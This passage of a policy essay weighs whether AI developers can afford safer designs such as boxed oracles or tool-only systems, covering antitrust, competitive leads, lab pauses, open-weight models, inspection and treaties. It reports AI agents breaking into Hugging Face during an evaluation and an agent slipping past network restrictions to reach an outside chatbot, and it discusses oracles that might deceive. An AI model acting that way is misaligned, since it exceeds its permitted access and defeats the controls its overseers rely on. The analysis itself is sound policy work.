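| Nobody trains past a given perplexity until monitoring improves | Uncertain, because it sets a safety condition but also limits the quality of products |
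| Agents ask before changing anything outside a test copy | A product standard, which the court would weigh |
| Nobody sells agents | Probably a restriction of output, even if the companies call it a standard |
| Cloud companies refuse to serve developers that reject the standard | A possible boycott, and risky for every company involved |

The legal risk tends to be higher for less competitive designs. Developers could probably agree legally to require an approval button if they wrote the standard through an open process. But an agreement to sell only boxed oracles or tool-only AI would remove products that customers want, and antitrust law is meant to prevent rivals from agreeing to do that.

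### Exemptions and government-run standards

In his September essay, Amodei suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, without taking part in them itself. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. A waiver needs political support, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. If the companies went ahead without one, they would have to find out in court whether their agreement was legal.

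Some existing procedures would reduce the risk without removing it:

- The Justice Department can review a planned agreement and say whether it intends to challenge it, but private plaintiffs can still sue.
- A 2004 law limits damages against organisations that develop standards if they notify the government, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part.
- The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises, but the government must first find that national defence requires it.

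The White House accord is unlikely to provide similar protection by itself. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that federal officials' tacit approval didn't excuse price fixing by oil companies, because Congress hadn't given those officials the power to grant immunity.

Congress could write an antitrust exemption that covered shared tests, incident reports and specified design requirements, but not prices, customers or release dates. Officials could attend the meetings and publish the results, and smaller developers could have a vote, so that the largest companies couldn't write a standard that only they could afford to meet. The exemption could expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

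A government agency could instead convene the experts, choose the standard itself and make it compulsory. Companies would then be obeying a rule rather than agreeing with their rivals. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit say they don't object to developers asking Congress or the White House for regulation or for an exemption. But an exemption would only permit developers to agree. Any company that preferred to keep selling agents could refuse to join and would gain the customers that the others gave up.

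## A leading developer adopting a costly design alone

A leading developer can adopt a safe design without waiting for a law or for its rivals to agree, but any delay the design causes shortens its lead. If its nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up about half of that lead, and a twelve-month delay would leave the developer nine months behind.

A design can also slow everything the developer does from then on. If the developer works at a pace that is a fraction s below its rival's, a lead of L months lasts for

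L / s

months. A slowdown of 20% would use up a three-month lead in 15 months, while a slowdown of 5% would take five years to do so.

### How long the leads are

When Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic would delay its next model, he said that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the main Chinese developers (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*). He was explaining why a six-week delay was a large sacrifice, so he had a reason to make these leads sound short. If "a few months" means eight to 16 weeks, six weeks is between 38% and 75% of such a lead.

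Other evidence is imprecise but consistent with his figures. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's best models lagged America's by "several months or more". Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" on model intelligence and that America's advantage was mainly in computing power. Among American companies, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 53 points on 7 September, and Anthropic ahead with 58 by the end of the month.

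Amodei wrote in September that if American companies together slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead (quoted in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A company that acts alone has less room to slow down, because its lead over its American rivals is shorter.

The leading developer also has to guess how long its lead is, because it can't see what its rivals have yet to release. If the lead is somewhere between one month and five, a six-week delay might use 30% of it or all of it. Faster progress also shortens the lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a rival speeds up just as much, it can close a gap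 in ability in three months that used to take six, but the time people need to read an oracle's answers doesn't shrink in the same way.

### Paying out of profits

A company that earns enough can sell a safer system at the old price and accept a smaller profit. OpenAI did this on a small scale in August 2026. Its new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

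Gan's formula is based on a developer's total computing power doubling every six months. By that formula, an 18-month programme would take about 19 months if all of the developer's research needed 20% more computing power. The extra month would use up a third of a three-month lead. Without that growth in computing power, the delay would be about 1.7 months. OpenAI's delay should be shorter because the monitoring covers only part of its work.

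A rich company could pay much larger bills. The $81 billion Anthropic raised when it went public in November 2026 could pay a boxed oracle's reviewers for 26 years at the higher estimate of $3.1 billion a year. But money spent on reviewers can't be spent on computing power. Suppose two companies each spend $20 billion a year on computing and one moves $5 billion of it to safety. Under Gan's square-root assumption, that company's pace of research would fall to 87% (√0.75) of its rival's, and a three-month lead would last about 22 months.

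Profits help even less when a safe design causes delays or reduces sales. A developer's wealth doesn't enable two hundred verification specialists to finish a proof in a month. A company that chooses not to build AI agents also loses the sales that would have paid for that choice.

Semafor argues that "safety is the product", so OpenAI had a commercial reason to stop and fix its models. This is plausible when the failure harms the customer, as when an agent deletes a company's files. Customers would have less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

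### The Race to the Top

A leader might instead persuade its rivals to copy the design. Anthropic tries to show that a responsible practice is possible, then relies on competition for staff, customers and good publicity to spread it. Amodei calls this strategy the "Race to the Top" and says the name doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes.

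Amodei considers these effects very strong but offers no measurements. They probably work best for cheap practices. Suppose a practice attracts 20 researchers, each worth $5 million a year to their employer, or $100 million in total. A rival would pay $10 million a year to copy the practice and win them back, but it wouldn't give up $15 billion in agent sales to do so.

A demonstration can still help if rivals overestimate a design's disadvantages. If a leader ran its drug research through a boxed oracle for a year and lost little time, others could adopt the design with more confidence. If the oracle proved as slow as they feared, the experiment would confirm their reasons for avoiding it.

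In a recent example, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give embedded outside evaluators roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, calls both commitments excellent but says the companies haven't provided the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect and such access is expensive and annoying. If so, a practice far cheaper than any of the three designs spread quickly, but in a weaker form than promised.

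The strategy may also speed up the race. Amodei admits that it works better for the company in front, and that being in front "also accelerates the field". thezvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that the strategy works from behind, though less powerfully, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

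Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much sooner the field arrives and how much safer the copied practices make it, and nobody has measured either. In Gan's baseline, bringing every developer to the end of the takeoff period a month sooner adds about 0.08 to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. The leader's example would have to cut the hazard by about 6% to offset each month.

A costly design also makes this strategy harder, because the leader uses up its lead by adopting the design and, according to Amodei, has less influence over its rivals once it has fallen behind. For the strategy to work, the other developers would have to copy the design soon after the leader adopted it.

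### A restricted system for a decisive task

A leading developer might not need to sell the safe design. It could build a restricted system and use it for one task that changes the situation for every developer before its lead runs out. Yudkowsky calls such a step, if sufficiently drastic, a "pivotal act". Performance competitiveness matters much less here because the system has to be good at only one task, but it still has to be ready in time.

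If the leader is three months ahead and the restricted system takes a month longer than a conventional one, two months remain to do the task and make the result count. Three possible tasks show how hard that would be:

- A boxed oracle could look for a training method that makes agents safe at almost no cost. Rivals would have little reason to refuse it, but people would first have to establish that it worked, and they would be relying on an oracle that might be mistaken or deceptive.
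- A tool that writes machine-checked proofs could help repair the software that rogue agents attack. A proof checker would make the repairs trustworthy. Installing them everywhere could take longer than the lead lasts, though, and rivals would go on building more dangerous agents.
- A restricted system could help researchers demonstrate that conventional systems would escape control. If governments could check the evidence, they might impose a common rule, but they would have to do it within two months.

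OpenAI's work in September 2026 included a small example of the second kind. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found an exploitable flaw in Brotli, a compression tool used in a lot of web software, and Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions for everyone. However, OpenAI found the flaw using teams of agents rather than a restricted system. Repairing one tool also didn't change the race.

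A company could also use its system to stop its rivals by force. Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning to do this is harmful, because other developers and governments would have good reason to distrust the company. They might then race harder to avoid being stopped.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI says it first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to execute code "fairly quickly" and then examined each type of work separately.

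On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

Anthropic responded that it didn't need to slow down. But by 31 August, after incidents of its own, it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

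OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, according to a September report in Fortune (2026). This suggests that most research continued, though the disruption could still have been substantial. Researchers can run more small experiments while the largest run is on hold, and the count treats small and large experiments the same.

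The September pause was broader, and it is the closest any frontier developer has come to working without agents. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

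OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October and disclosed this three weeks later (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the day of the incident, so the wider pause may have been shorter. OpenAI described part of what it resumed as "internal inference", which suggests that customers kept their agents throughout. The company itself relied on teams of agents during the pause to test whether its restricted environments would hold.

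In November OpenAI said this pause had come at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). It didn't put a figure on the cost. Three pieces of evidence bear on the claim:

- OpenAI abandoned the affected model instead of resuming its training, so it lost whatever computing power it had spent on the run.
- Eleven days is 12% of a three-month lead. If all of OpenAI's progress had stopped, Gan's model would lower its chance of winning the market by about half a percentage point.
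- Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th. Both companies must have done most of the work before the pause, so their launches show how close the competition was but not what the pause cost.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably had a more direct commercial cost, because OpenAI lost a product it had planned to release in October. OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. However, the decision concerned one model, and OpenAI did not stop building agents.

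### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, had dared both companies in September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their calls for pacing were a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. It has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and is moving over 100 more.

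Anthropic has set a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends that a law require a much longer wait, but he says even a short one prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Anthropic has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

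The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though they had fallen below their offer price the week before. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, especially since the essay announcing it covered much else. OpenAI published its call for shared limits on the same day but didn't promise a matching delay.

### From a pause to a permanent design

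The following comparison treats each pause as if it had stopped all of a developer's progress, which overstates the cost of OpenAI's:

| Restraint | Delay | Share of a three-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks | 15% |
| OpenAI's September pause | At most 11 days | 12% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | At least 46% |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 37 days, in Gould and Bostock's model of a general rule | 41% |
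| A design that takes a year longer | 12 months | 400% |

The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop some of its most valuable work for days or weeks and then resume it. But multiplying the cost of the September pause by 33 would be the wrong way to estimate the cost of a year without agents. The first weeks are unusually cheap because customers may put up with a short interruption that they would not accept for a year, and staff can spend a few weeks on security repairs that they would otherwise have put off. On the other hand, a company that planned from the start to work without agents wouldn't have expensive computers standing idle while it reorganised.

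The companies also used the time to make conventional systems safer. OpenAI tightened its restrictions and resumed training agents, and Anthropic expects to start its next model in January. Neither company tested whether customers would stay with a developer that sold only oracles or tools. In August, while OpenAI was still slowing its work, Aguirre said that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

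OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Each company decides for itself whether its condition is met.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to the capabilities of its models, used to commit the company to pausing development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Shlegeris's "rushed reasonable developer" would want the same exception, because it fears what a less careful rival would do with the lead.

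The new policy doesn't conflict with the delay Anthropic announced in November, because a company can choose to wait without having promised to. But if American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, the leader will seldom be far enough ahead to make a pause likely. A permanent design would demand more than the promise Anthropic withdrew, because a pause can end once the safeguards are ready, whereas the developer would have to keep accepting the competitive disadvantage of a boxed oracle or a tool-only product after its lead had gone.

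## Foreign rivals, open-weight models and verification

A national law could help that developer by requiring every domestic rival to adopt the same design. But it wouldn't bind developers in other countries, and some companies and users at home would find ways around it.

### Ways around a national rule

If the United States allowed only tool AI, a foreign developer could keep selling agents everywhere else and put the income into its next model. Even if Washington blocked those agents at home, American exporters would still have to compete with foreign companies that used them.

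An American developer could also move. *How to not build AGI*, the enforcement chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, notes that a company can generally get around a local prohibition by changing location. A company can avoid a law on training on American soil by training its model abroad, but moving doesn't help if the law covers everything it sells to Americans.

A developer can send a model's parameters abroad in minutes but can't move a data centre that quickly, so controls on chips could limit where it relocates. But the chip rule the US Commerce Department announced in November 2026 would do little to keep American developers at home. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

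Users can get round the law without moving to another jurisdiction by running a downloaded open-weight model in a loop. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, "genuinely capable" of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Users can also remove such a model's guardrails (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly leaves out open-weight models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

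Congress could ban publishing these models, but people would keep the copies they already had. A ban on using them as agents would still have some effect, because a bank with regular audits would probably obey it even if many hobbyists didn't.

A developer could sell only tools while secretly using agents in its own laboratory, where the agents could help it finish its next model sooner. Anthropic reported running 30,000 agents at once on an internal platform, so such use could be extensive.

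### How long a rule could hold alone

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of general capability, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so the lag hasn't been shrinking on this measure.

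Other measures show a longer lag. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM 5.3, and found it four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on longer exercises, which are the better guide for a rule about agents. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the same model "significantly less capable" at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, argues from admittedly imperfect data that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That correction would raise Epoch AI's figure to nearly eight months.

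The formula for how long a single company's lead lasts, L / s, also applies to regulated developers as a group:

| Effect of the rule on regulated developers | If open-weight models are 4 months behind | If they are 8 months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stops | Lead lasts 4 months | Lead lasts 8 months |
| Progress slows by half | 8 months | 16 months |
| Progress slows by 20% | 20 months | 40 months |
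| Progress continues, but nobody may sell agents | Rival agents available at once, 4 months behind | Rival agents available at once, 8 months behind |

Under a tool-only rule, legal chatbots would face competition from the first day, because open-weight agents already exist. A customer would have to choose between the newest legal chatbot and an illegal agent a few months out of date. For a coding task of 300 steps, the chatbot's better answers might not make up for the ten hours of a person's time needed to use it.

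The lead could last longer than the table suggests, because some open-weight developers may train their models on answers from stronger closed models and would then slow down when the leaders did. But a strict rule could drive researchers and investors to unregulated companies. An out-of-date model can also be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

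A rule would be even harder to enforce after a year, because open-weight models would no longer need a data centre. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier AI within a year. Officials would then have to look for illegal agents on desktop computers.

If more countries agreed to pause, rivals would take longer to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the paper says the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

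### What an inspector can check

Countries that agreed on a rule would want to know whether the others were obeying it, and a limit on computing power is the easiest rule to check. Training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and enough electricity to run them, and few companies make the chips. Software is harder to check because, as Aguirre notes, it costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can change in an instant.

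A design rule depends mostly on software and on what people do with it. A boxed oracle and an agent can use the same model on the same chips, with the same electricity bill. The table compares what inspectors would need:

| Rule | Evidence available | Easiest violation | Access needed to detect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on computing power | Chip sales, buildings, electricity use | Training at an undeclared site | Supply records, intelligence reports, site visits |
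| Boxed oracle | Network equipment, connection logs, training records | Letting software act on the answers | The sealed site and the systems that receive its answers |
| Fully verified system | The proof, the specification and the world model | Running a version that the proof doesn't cover | The software in use, and tests of the world model |
| Tool-only AI | The product, training records, logs of requests | Running the model in a loop | The developer's and customers' systems, or the user's own computer if the model is open-weight |

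Annual inspections would give little assurance that an oracle remained boxed, because its operators could connect it to a network the day after an inspection. Inspectors would need to stay on site or install monitoring equipment that the operators couldn't alter.

A verified system would be easier to check, because an inspector could rerun the proof and compare a hash of the approved software with a hash of the software in use. But two governments might disagree about whether the specification covered enough kinds of harm. Inspectors from a rival country would also have to see software that the developer wanted to keep secret.

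Tool-only AI is the hardest to verify because the model may be identical to one that runs an agent. An inspector could look for training on long tasks with software tools, but a company could argue that some of that training improves the model's advice.

Chips with built-in security features could supply some of the missing evidence. Those that Aguirre describes could:

- report their location;
- connect only to other chips on an approved list;
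- run a model for a limited amount of computation before needing new permission;
- produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and computing power used in training.

The training record could show how a developer rewarded an oracle. If a model's owner refused an inspection, a regulator could shut the model down by withholding permission. However, none of these features would show whether a person or a program acted on the model's answers. Aguirre proposes them mainly to enforce limits on computing power.

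### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at the institute, propose a treaty that limits training and research and prescribes no design. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prevented anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe to do so, possibly for decades. The main terms are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
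- Nobody may keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Intelligence and police agencies find existing chips, and the coalition tracks new ones. Inspectors have continuing access to the chips, at least at first, to check whether they are training new models or running existing ones.
- Members prohibit research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. They check by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence.

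The upper threshold is a thousandth of Aguirre's example cap. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times as much computation as the threshold allows.

The chip limit would keep an unmonitored group of 16 H100s from quickly reaching the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, but not the lower limit of 10²². If each chip does roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the group does 8 × 10¹⁵, so it would take about four years to reach the upper limit and two weeks to reach the lower one.

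The same arithmetic explains the ban on research. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one during the third year. A single invention can also cut the computation needed suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2.

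Countries would enter the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grew. The coalition could attract others with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or pressure them with sanctions. It would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed outside. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt the project.

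The plan relies on several assumptions:

- Leaders in Washington and Beijing come to see the danger as serious enough to stop.
- The United States and China can persuade or compel almost everyone else to comply.
- Advanced AI continues to need large numbers of specialised chips.
- Few enough people can do the prohibited research for governments to keep track of them. The estimate is thousands or tens of thousands.
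- The agreement starts before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. The last assumption has become more doubtful since they wrote the proposal. They wanted to stop development before AI could automate AI research, but Anthropic says Claude already writes most of the company's code. The agreement would let companies keep using existing models. If one of those models could do much of the work of designing its successor, inspectors would have to control how people used it, which would be much more intrusive and difficult than controlling training.

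Like Aguirre's cap, the treaty's limit would apply to every design, and companies could keep selling agents based on existing models. But a ten-year halt would leave time even for the six-year proof of a program the size of Bun. The conditions for lifting the halt could include a consensus that alignment methods work and a globally monitored project to build advanced AI. That project could adopt a slow design without competitive pressure.

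An earlier paper from the same institute, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), discusses a world in which countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage. It warns that this would be stable only if each country could see and disrupt its rivals' projects. Boxed oracles would make that stability harder to achieve, because a well-sealed facility is harder for a rival to watch.

### The China objection

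Opponents of AI regulation argue that slowing down at home would give the lead to an authoritarian state. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces this argument through speeches and company submissions to the US government. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. OpenAI wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

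The objection is serious for anyone who proposes a design that slows development. If China is six months behind and a design slows American developers by 20%, the lead lasts 30 months. If the design stops their progress for a year, China is six months ahead by the end. The Chinese government would then have the most capable AI and might use it for surveillance and war, and American law would not govern how China built it.

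Abiri replies that the argument for giving up regulation depends on three assumptions, one of which is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that gives up safety for speed soon loses what it gained. But if leads disappear that quickly, a country that adopts a slow design will also fall behind quickly.

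Abiri disputes another assumption, that safety rules greatly slow innovation. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that companies report smoother development under well-designed ones, and that environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. He also cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

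Like Scott Alexander's low estimate of compliance costs, this supports laws on testing and reporting but doesn't help much with the three designs. Unlike an electric car, which still takes its owner to work, a tool-only system can't do the unattended jobs that an agent does.

The remaining assumption is that winning the race makes a country safer. Abiri disputes this because he thinks that racing without safeguards would spread the means for cyberattacks and biological weapons and eventually lead to the release of AI that nobody can control. This argument does apply to uncompetitive safe designs, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system that escapes its control. But it will persuade only people who think conventional systems are that dangerous. If American leaders believed it and Chinese leaders didn't, China would keep racing.

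Scher and colleagues therefore propose an agreement that would require both the United States and China to stop. They admit that it would give up the American lead and that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have published no common limits on it. In September they set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to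 exchange practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping came closer to agreeing on a design rule when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The principle would amount to a tool-only rule for those actions, but it wouldn't apply to commercial agents, and Bessent's quoted remarks don't define a major action or mention inspections. The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times gives a vaguer account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts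 to steer China-US relations* (2026), reporting only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

Three days before the meeting, the US government announced the new chip rule, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Export controls can slow a rival, which gives American developers more time to work on a safe but uncompetitive design, but they don't require anyone to use that time for safety. They may also make China less willing to let foreign inspectors track its chips.

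Britain is seeking a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit on 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
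- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of these requires a boxed, verified or tool-only system. An agent could satisfy the first guardrail if its monitoring worked and someone could stop it in time, so the guardrail is closer to a performance rule than a design rule. The AI Security Institute has promised to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month, and these may be more specific. If they required approval before an agent took certain actions, the compact would start to regulate design.

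Britain has put the international agreement on AI regulation ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). American support is doubtful, since Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He and Xi will probably meet again in Miami. Even if everyone signed in Manchester on schedule, that would be nearly a year from now. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, anyone could by then download a model about eight months more advanced than today's best closed ones.

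## Costly safe designs required in other industries

Governments have required safer, more expensive designs before. In 1976 American biologists had to start using bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, but by 1979 the government had eased much of that requirement. Since 1990 shipowners have had to build oil tankers with double hulls. Safety requirements for American nuclear plants kept getting stricter, and utilities stopped ordering new plants. Three cases can't show how often such rules succeed, but their differences suggest what a rule needs to succeed.

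### Disabled bacteria in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to insert genes from one organism into another, usually into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed turning the standard laboratory strain into a mutant that would soon die outside the laboratory, and he volunteered to engineer it, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*.

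The *E. coli* strain χ1776 can't grow without two chemicals it needs for its cell wall and DNA, and bile salts and ultraviolet light harm it. A second strain, DP50, was less disabled and more stable in the laboratory. But it survived better in the gut, and some of its cells regained the ability to make a missing nutrient and colonised germ-free animals, according to *D-Alanine-Controlled Transient Intestinal Mono-Colonization with Non-Laboratory-Adapted Commensal E. coli Strain HS*.

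In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most recombinant DNA research, issued guidelines that graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary room with open benches, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks, showers and treated air. The guidelines also graded forms of *E. coli* and required disabled ones for some experiments. *Safety Aspects of Genetically Modified Lactic Acid Bacteria* gives NIH's threshold for acceptable safety as an escape rate below 1 in 10⁸ cells. Ten litres of fluid with a billion bacteria per millilitre contain 10¹³ cells, so even at that rate 100,000 could escape. The guidelines therefore didn't rely on the strain alone, and they required special approval to grow more than ten litres of bacteria known to make a harmful product.

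The rules slowed research, though the evidence doesn't separate the effect of the disabled strains from that of the laboratories. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) acknowledged that research would be faster and markedly cheaper without the guidelines, mainly because physical containment was expensive. Douglas Hanahan, who joined a Harvard laboratory in 1979, told The Scientist that his group had to drive 225 miles to a permitted facility, where their experiments produced nothing. The experiments failed because the method of getting DNA into bacteria was inefficient, and he later improved it at least ten-thousand-fold. According to *Safety by design*, researchers eventually abandoned the disabled strain χ1776 for strains that were easier to work with.

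NIH enforced the guidelines by refusing to fund work that didn't comply. Scientists had to assess the hazards of their own experiments, and committees at their institutions reviewed the plans. Other federal research agencies soon adopted the same rules, but private companies didn't have to follow them. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research but lost enthusiasm after scientists objected.

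According to Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH at the time, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them hadn't consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain, K-12, was to become an epidemic pathogen. But NIH had included no procedure for changing the rules. Environmental reviews, two lawsuits, public hearings and 170 letters of comment followed, and the revised version took effect only in January 1979. It exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others, and provided for regular changes.

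The scientists who judged the danger to be small were also burdened by the rules, so their judgment should be treated with some caution. However, Curtiss himself came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and asked NIH to ease the requirements, according to the National Library of Medicine. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, a retrospective written fifty years later, also describes the early fears as greatly overstated. The requirement seems to have weakened mainly because researchers learned more about the danger.

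Some milder disabling features lasted, such as the inability to make an essential nutrient, which many laboratory strains still have. Researchers use this to identify cells that have taken up new DNA, by supplying the missing gene along with that DNA and seeing which cells grow without the nutrient. A feature that makes an organism safer can outlive the rule that required it if it also helps people do their work.

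### Double hulls on oil tankers

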